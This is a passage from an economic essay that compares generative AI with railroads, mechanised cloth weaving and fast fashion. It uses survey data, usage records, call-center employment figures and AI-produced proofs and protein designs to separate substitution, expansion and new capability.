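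market access = the sum, over all other counties, of population ÷ (trade cost)^*θ*

The trade cost is 1 plus the cost of shipping as a share of the goods' price, and *θ* measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. Suppose *θ* is 3 and a county trades with a city of 100,000 people. If shipping adds 50 percent to the price, the city contributes 100,000 ÷ 1.5³, or about 29,600, to the county's market access. If a railroad cuts the added cost to 10 percent, the city contributes about 75,100.

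Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how farmland prices responded to market access as the railroad network grew, and used the result to calculate what land would have been worth in 1890 without railroads. They assumed that workers could move freely to wherever they were best off. Land can't move, so in their model landowners receive the gains from a better location. Removing the railroads lowers the total value of farmland by 60 percent, equivalent to losing 3.2 percent of GNP every year.

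Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate is only slightly higher than the 2.7 percent that later researchers take from Fogel's work as the comparable figure. Fogel had to decide which land farmers would abandon. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated a loss for every county, including those where farmers would have kept growing crops but earned less from them, which may explain their higher figure. Both studies assume that the rest of the economy was working efficiently, and dropping that assumption changes the estimate much more than the difference in method does.

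### Factories that were too small

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) applied the market access method to manufacturing. They digitized census tables for 1860, 1870 and 1880 that gave each industry's revenue and costs by county. They defined a county's productivity as its manufacturers' revenue minus their spending on materials, labor and capital.

Companies tended to build railroads in places that were already growing, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg controlled for local track and relied on changes elsewhere in the network. Each standard deviation of extra growth in a county's market access went with a productivity gain of about 20 percent. Manufacturers gained mainly by producing more, not by getting more out of the same materials and workers.

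Producing more was valuable because many factories were too small. On average, manufacturers spent only about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue. Some could not borrow enough to expand, and others could charge high prices because they had little competition. Suppose a workshop spends $80 to make goods it sells for $100. If a railroad brings it new customers, and it now spends $160 and sells $200 of goods, its surplus rises from $20 to $40. The extra $20 is separate from any savings on freight.

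But the country gains nothing if the extra workers and materials come from an identical workshop in the next county, because that workshop loses the same $20. It gains if they come from somewhere they were less productive, or if the United States would not otherwise have had them. The estimated loss from removing the railroads therefore depends heavily on how many people would have lived in the country without railroads.

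| Population in 1890 without railroads | Loss of productivity, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% |
| 33% smaller | 14% |
| 66% smaller | 26.7% |

The middle row removes immigrants and the white children born to them in the United States. In the last row, the population is small enough that the remaining workers are as well off as with railroads. The losses in the table exclude the higher cost of transport. Even with an unchanged population, adding Fogel's 2.7 percent for this cost brings the total to 8.2 percent, three times his figure.

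Fogel thought his method would give an upper limit on the railroads' value, because it assumes that people would ship the same goods whatever the cost. That reasoning fails if extra production is worth more than the labor and materials that go into it. His formula overvalues new freight, but it also leaves out the gain from the extra factory production that the freight makes possible. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, that omitted gain is far larger than the overvaluation.

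The 26.7 percent figure mostly reflects a smaller population. Many of the missing people would have lived in Europe, and the calculation excludes what they would have produced there. The 5.5 percent figure is a better comparison with Fogel's estimate, but it understates the loss to workers, whose standard of living would fall by about a third with the same number of people crowded into places near water.

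Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that farms and other businesses were as far below their efficient size as factories in the same county. If only factories were too small, the largest estimated loss drops from 26.7 to 16.5 percent. In either case, their results imply that Fogel's canals would have been a much weaker substitute for railroads than he estimated. The canals would have prevented only 12 percent of the largest estimated loss, while keeping the railroads but doubling their rates would have prevented 67 percent. Railroad owners and lenders received only about 7 percent of the social return in 1890.

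### Cotton cloth and the people who wove it

Cheaper production can create jobs or destroy them, depending on how much more people buy. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen describes both outcomes in the American cotton industry. During the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that many people owned only one set of clothes, and they bought far more as the price fell.

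By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had plenty of cloth, and lower prices no longer raised sales enough to make up for the labor that machines saved. American makers of woven fabric employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused part of that fall, especially from the 1990s on.

A straight demand line can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose the price of cloth moves with the labor needed to make it, and people buy 10 more yards a year for each 10-minute reduction in that labor.

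| Labor per yard | Yards bought per person | Labor needed per person |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 10 | 15 hours |
| 50 minutes | 50 | about 42 hours |
| 10 minutes | 90 | 15 hours |

With each step down the table, a yard takes 40 fewer minutes of labor and the industry sells 40 more yards. The first step multiplies sales by five, so the industry needs more workers. The second less than doubles sales but cuts labor per yard by four-fifths, so most of the jobs disappear.

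Substitution also accounts for a rising share of the gain. When the labor per yard falls from 90 minutes to 50, buyers save the cost of 400 minutes of labor on the 10 yards they already bought and gain the equivalent of 800 minutes from 40 new yards, so substitution accounts for a third of the total. When it falls from 50 minutes to 10, they save the cost of 2,000 minutes on the 50 yards they already bought and again gain 800 from 40 new yards, so substitution accounts for 71 percent. The same technology can therefore mainly create new uses at first and mainly make existing ones cheaper later. Demand may also pick up again, as it did when fast fashion companies persuaded people to buy clothes more often.

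### Goods without an earlier price

Fogel could find a price for canal freight, and Leunig could estimate what the time spent walking was worth. Neither approach works for something nobody could do before at any price. In such cases, economists sometimes extend the demand curve up to the price at which nobody would buy, but the result depends on a part of the curve they can't observe.

In the freight example, two demand curves fit the two known prices exactly but give different values for having the railroad instead of no transport at all. If demand is a straight line, it reaches zero at 16.5 cents and the railroad is worth $7.5 million a year. If shippers would spend $1.5 million at any price, demand never reaches zero and the calculated value is infinite.

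Another approach is to compare a technology with a loose substitute. Leunig reports that the historian Gerben Bakker estimated cinema's value in 1938 by comparing it with live entertainment. Bakker found a social saving of 2.3 percent of GDP in the United States and 0.32 percent in Britain, where live shows were much cheaper. But this method doesn't separately value whatever audiences could get only from films.

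Estimates based on freight rates can also miss the value of a wider choice of goods. By 1897 the Sears mail-order catalog had 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products, and the business relied on fast, dependable delivery across the country. Multiplying the weight of its parcels by the saving on transport would count almost none of the value of that choice. Paul David argued in 1969 that savings from large-scale production could make the railroads' benefits ten times the usual estimates, although he didn't name any industries where this had happened.

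Without railroads, engineers might have done more to improve canal boats and road vehicles, so a calculation that uses the actual boats and wagons of 1890 could overstate the loss. The totals also don't show who gained and who lost. For example, an estimate of freight costs leaves out the harm to the Native Americans whom the railroads helped to dispossess.

Estimates of a technology's value also depend on the year chosen. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that steam engines were worth only about 0.2 percent of British GDP in 1800, when they mostly pumped water and drove machinery. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened thirty years later.

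## What generative AI replaces and what it newly makes possible

Like the railroads, generative AI can both replace older ways of working and lead people to do more. It is substitution when a shop owner uses AI to write her usual monthly newsletter in half the time, and expansion when she starts writing one every week because it takes so little effort. New capability, in the strict sense, is work that nobody could do before with any amount of time or money, such as proving a theorem that everyone who tried had failed to prove.

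Much of the evidence about AI's benefits comes from asking people how much time it saves. Hours saved measure substitution well but expansion poorly. Suppose an analyst draws 10 charts a week at an hour each, and AI cuts the time to 15 minutes. If she still draws 10, she saves 7.5 hours. If she draws 40, she still works 10 hours, so a record of her hours shows no saving.

A survey might instead ask how much longer the same work would take without AI. She would truthfully answer 30 hours, but that overstates her gain, because she would never have spent an hour on each of the 30 extra charts. Each one is worth between 15 minutes and an hour of her time. If those values are spread evenly, the average gain is 22.5 minutes per chart, after subtracting the 15 minutes each takes with AI. Fogel's formula for railroads similarly overstates the gain from new freight.

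| Way of counting the gain | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Fall in hours worked | 0 |
| Time saved on the 10 old charts | 7.5 |
| The same, plus the gain from 30 new charts | 18.75 |
| Extra time 40 charts would take without AI | 30 |

Neither question works for new capability, because nobody can say how many hours a task takes a person who can't do it.

### Usage records and call centers

AI companies' usage records seem at first to show a lot of substitution. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which people handed over a whole task rose from 27 percent in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77 percent of uses were automation, meaning Claude completed the task with little or no collaboration.

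These figures describe how people divided the work with Claude, but they don't show whether anyone would have done the work otherwise. If a company has Claude sort a million old customer emails that no employee would ever have read, it automates the task without replacing anyone. Over the same months, the share of tasks that involved writing new code rose from 4.1 to 8.6 percent, while debugging fell from 16.1 to 13.3 percent. The code may have needed fewer repairs, or people may have begun writing programs they would once have gone without.

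Call centers are a better place to look for substitution, because chatbots do much the same job as the staff. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

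The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but chatbots may not have caused it. Revelio's comparison with other jobs is stronger evidence that they did. In middle-income countries, call center employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown can't easily explain that difference, but something that affected only call centers might, such as better websites that let customers solve their own problems. TP, one of the largest call center operators, expects to save €150 million to €170 million a year from a program that combines AI with other cost cuts, so its estimate doesn't isolate AI's effect either.

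Other reports describe growth. Rogelberg writes in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment is still rising fast. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) makes a similar point about outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, many of them outside call centers. Companies may also be moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones. That could cause job losses in rich countries even without AI, but it would not explain a fall in the number of jobs worldwide.

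Staff numbers are also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. If customers made 10 percent more requests while employment fell by 5.3 percent, requests per worker rose by 16 percent (1.10 ÷ 0.947). To measure the effect of chatbots, a researcher would need to compare similar call centers that adopted them at different times, and count requests as well as workers.

Whatever the cause, people who leave call centers in middle-income countries often do badly. Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8 percent of those who change jobs move into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

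### Work that would have stayed undone

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise (Anthropic, 2025). Their examples included interactive dashboards, extra testing, exploratory research and fixes for small annoyances they called "papercuts". For most types of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing much more.

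The 27 percent figure is imprecise because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* let respondents choose only from bands 20 points wide, starting with 0 to 20 percent. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands, the true average could be anywhere from 17 to 37 percent, and someone who thought none of the work was new would have counted as 10 percent.

Staff also said that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and got 50 percent more done. Treating both figures as shares of output gives a rough estimate of how much of the increase was expansion. Someone who used to produce 100 units now produces 150, and Claude helps with 88.5 of them. Without Claude, nobody would have done 27 percent of those, or about 24 units. Somebody would have done the other 26 of the 50 extra units anyway, perhaps a colleague or the same person a few months later. On these figures, expansion accounts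 for about half of the additional output.

Work that people would otherwise have skipped probably accounts for less than half of the additional value. People usually skip a task because it isn't worth the effort, so a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand is likely to matter less than a feature customers were waiting for. The respondents were also not anonymous or randomly selected, and they worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic points out that METR, a nonprofit that studies AI, found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. The company's records do confirm an increase in volume. Code changes per engineer per day rose by 67 percent after the engineering department adopted Anthropic's coding tool.

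A year later, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Because the study followed the same people, hiring more productive staff can't explain the increase. The increase could still reflect growth in the business, since sales representatives close more deals when more customers want the product.

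By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention therefore seems to be limiting expansion, because extra reports are worth nothing if nobody reads them, however easy they are to write.

Evidence from other companies is less detailed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, which is what substitution would look like at a company that prefers not to fire anyone. They also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI, as factory owners had to do with electric motors. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, so the interviews leave out companies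 that tried AI and gave up.

The same machine can replace labor and expand production. *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an essay by an economic historian, gives the example of the mechanical thresher, which replaced the most exhausting work of the wheat harvest but also let farmers cultivate more land. The essay predicts that people will use AI to write programs for themselves or a small group, which nobody would have paid a programmer to do. Such programs may be disposable, as the fast fashion comparison implies, and still be worth making.

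### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. AI had therefore replaced some of their work and given them time to do more of the rest.

Some of the seven hours may not be a real saving. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what AI produced. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, someone who spends a quarter of them checking saves only about five and a quarter. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so the sample may contain too many heavy users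 of AI.

About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said the main obstacle to their research had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them, and one in ten turned out to be right. With AI it thinks of 20 and can test 12, so its backlog grows by 8 a month. Counting ideas would suggest that output had doubled, although discoveries rose only 20 percent, from 1 to 1.2 a month.

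The laboratory can do better if AI also helps it choose what to test. If 15 percent of the 12 hypotheses are right, it makes 1.8 discoveries a month. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that this choice becomes the main problem once reasoning is abundant, and that it should depend on how plausible a hypothesis is, what the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. A growing backlog therefore has some value if the laboratory tests the best ideas first.

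Scientists mostly use AI for ordinary tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Its main result, as summarized in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest.

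New capability may still be important. When usage is measured in messages, a request to shorten an abstract counts as much as one that leads to a major proof, so usage records will always make new capability look rare.

Scientists' expectations about AI are not evidence of discoveries. OpenAI asked 250 respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Nearly 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The most common reason was that AI would complete research tasks faster, which is a forecast of substitution.

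### The local smoothing conjecture

If circular ripples on a pond travel inward, they meet in the middle and briefly form a much taller wave. The local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus like this. A wave may be very concentrated at one moment, but it can't stay that way because its parts keep moving in different directions. The conjecture states how much smaller the wave must be when averaged over a short period than it can be at its most concentrated moment.

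The conjecture also limits how much thin tubes pointing in different directions can overlap. A narrow beam travels along such a tube, and if many tubes overlapped too much, their beams would pile up more than the conjecture allows. The conjecture therefore implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room someone needs to turn a needle in every direction. The original conjecture also implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the study of waves.

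Mathematicians had made progress toward proving local smoothing for decades. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang published a proof for waves in two dimensions in 2020, and mathematicians settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models then proved local smoothing in full on October 18, 2026. By the next day the proof also existed in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI released both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

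The proof was an example of new capability when it appeared. Specialists had wanted one for 35 years, and nobody could supply it at any price. It also contradicts an argument that was common a year earlier. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) argues that a language model can recombine what people have written but can't produce a truly novel idea, because such an idea leaves no trace in the text the model learned from. The models had no existing proof of the conjecture to copy. Even if they only recombined known techniques, most human proofs do that too.

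AI can't yet prove whatever people ask it to. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. That is remarkable for open research problems, but a mathematician who needs one particular theorem may still have to prove it without help.

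A proof may also be worth less to mathematicians if they learn little from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. By their standard, a correct proof that no person understands gives mathematicians only part of what they want, and explaining it is new work for people.

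### Proteins designed by a language model

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. UA.News put the overall success rate at about 11 percent in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

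Although the proteins were new, biologists already had specialized AI models for designing proteins, and some of those models helped supply sequences and choose candidates for OpenAI's tests. For a laboratory that knows how to use these specialized tools, a general-purpose model mainly replaces them. For a laboratory that doesn't, it may be closer to a new capability, although that laboratory could previously have hired or collaborated with someone who knew how to use them.

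The designs also needed testing. If each had an independent 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory would have to make 20 to have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one that binds. A protein that binds to its target is still far from being a useful drug. Codreanu told Hall that people can check a mathematical proof against formal rules but have to build a predicted protein and test it in a living system. This difference helps explain why the clearest cases of new capability have come from mathematics.

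### Proofs that people might have found later

One can object that even the local smoothing proof is only a faster substitute for human work. Mathematicians were getting closer and might have proved the theorem themselves in ten or fifty years. AI would then have supplied the same result sooner, as a railroad delivers the same wheat sooner than a canal boat.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a case that fits the objection well. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they published, he described the problem to an AI system called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's own answer first. The case fits the objection because people had already found that answer themselves. Co-Scientist would also have saved the team less than a decade,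 because it supplied only the hypothesis, and they would still have needed experiments to confirm it.

The reply to the objection is that a delay without end amounts to absence. If people would have needed a thousand years to find a proof, it makes little difference to anyone alive whether we call it late or impossible. The two descriptions lie at opposite ends of one scale, and simple arithmetic shows what lies between them. Suppose a theorem is equally useful every year from the day someone proves it, and that people value each year's benefit 3 percent less than the previous year's. If mathematicians would have found it after *T* years, the share of its total value that AI deserves credit for is

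1 − 1 ÷ 1.03^*T*

| Years people would have needed | Share of the value due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 64% |
| 100 | 95% |
| They would never have found it | 100% |

Richard White uses the same logic to criticize the transcontinental railroads. We can only estimate how long mathematicians would have taken without AI. According to Hall, some AI proofs have led to accusations that companies scooped academics. Where a mathematician really was about to publish the same result, AI brought it forward by only months. For local smoothing, the success in two dimensions and the three-dimensional Kakeya result suggest that people were not permanently stuck. But the two-dimensional case took nearly thirty years, and the full conjecture covers every dimension. It seems plausible that mathematicians would have needed decades more without AI, in which case most of the value would come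 from AI.

The objection is also weaker when applied to many problems than to one. Mathematicians might have solved almost any of the 372 problems if enough of them had worked on nothing else, but there aren't enough mathematicians to do that for all 372 at once. If each problem would have taken a team two years, all of them would have taken 744 team-years.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of science as well as its speed. Cosmologists and geneticists face enormous numbers of possible models. Evaluating one is ordinary work, but someone who evaluated one a day would need more than 2,700 years to get through a million. This is a good argument that AI could make new discoveries possible, though searching a million models is useful only if there is something to find and enough data to recognize it.

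### What each comparison predicts

The historical comparisons differ in the mix of substitution, expansion and new capability they lead one to expect from AI.

| Comparison | Main prediction | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Expansion, mostly where the old way was expensive | Use rises sharply when prices fall, and customers produce and sell more |
| Internet | Substitution first, then new capability that outsiders invent | New firms earn money from products with no earlier equivalent |
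| Fast fashion | Expansion, with each item used less | People make many more items but soon abandon them |
| Factory electricity | Substitution until firms reorganize, then expansion | Firms that reorganize pull ahead of those that only buy the tools |

The railroad and fast fashion comparisons both imply that people will make much more, so a rise in the number of programs, reports or pictures doesn't show which one fits AI better. That depends on what happens afterward. AI resembles the railroads in this respect if people still use most AI-written programs a year later, or if the companies that use them sell more, and it resembles fast fashion if people open most of the programs only once.

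New firms are the obvious place to look for the internet's pattern, but official statistics may record them late. Esposito and Zhang show that by 1998, 42 percent of workers on American payrolls were at firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms shrank before newer ones had grown enough to make up for it, so an observer in the early 1980s would have seen mainly substitution.

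For AI, Esposito and Zhang find no relationship up to early 2026 between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs its firms created or cut. Their model predicts this for a technology that spreads gradually, but they acknowledge the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Studies of business applications and registrations do find 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a company. This may be an early sign of expansion or new capability, or it may be substitution if, for example, the new firms are one-person design studios taking customers from larger ones.

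Researchers could separate these cases better by asking survey respondents about a specific piece of work instead of hours saved. Anthropic's question, whether anyone would have done the work without AI, distinguishes substitution from the rest. Asking whether anyone could have done it without AI would separate expansion from new capability. Asking three months later whether anyone still uses the result would test the fast fashion comparison. People are poor judges of what they would have done without AI, so a company could also give an AI tool to a random half of its teams and compare what each half finishes, sells and throws away.
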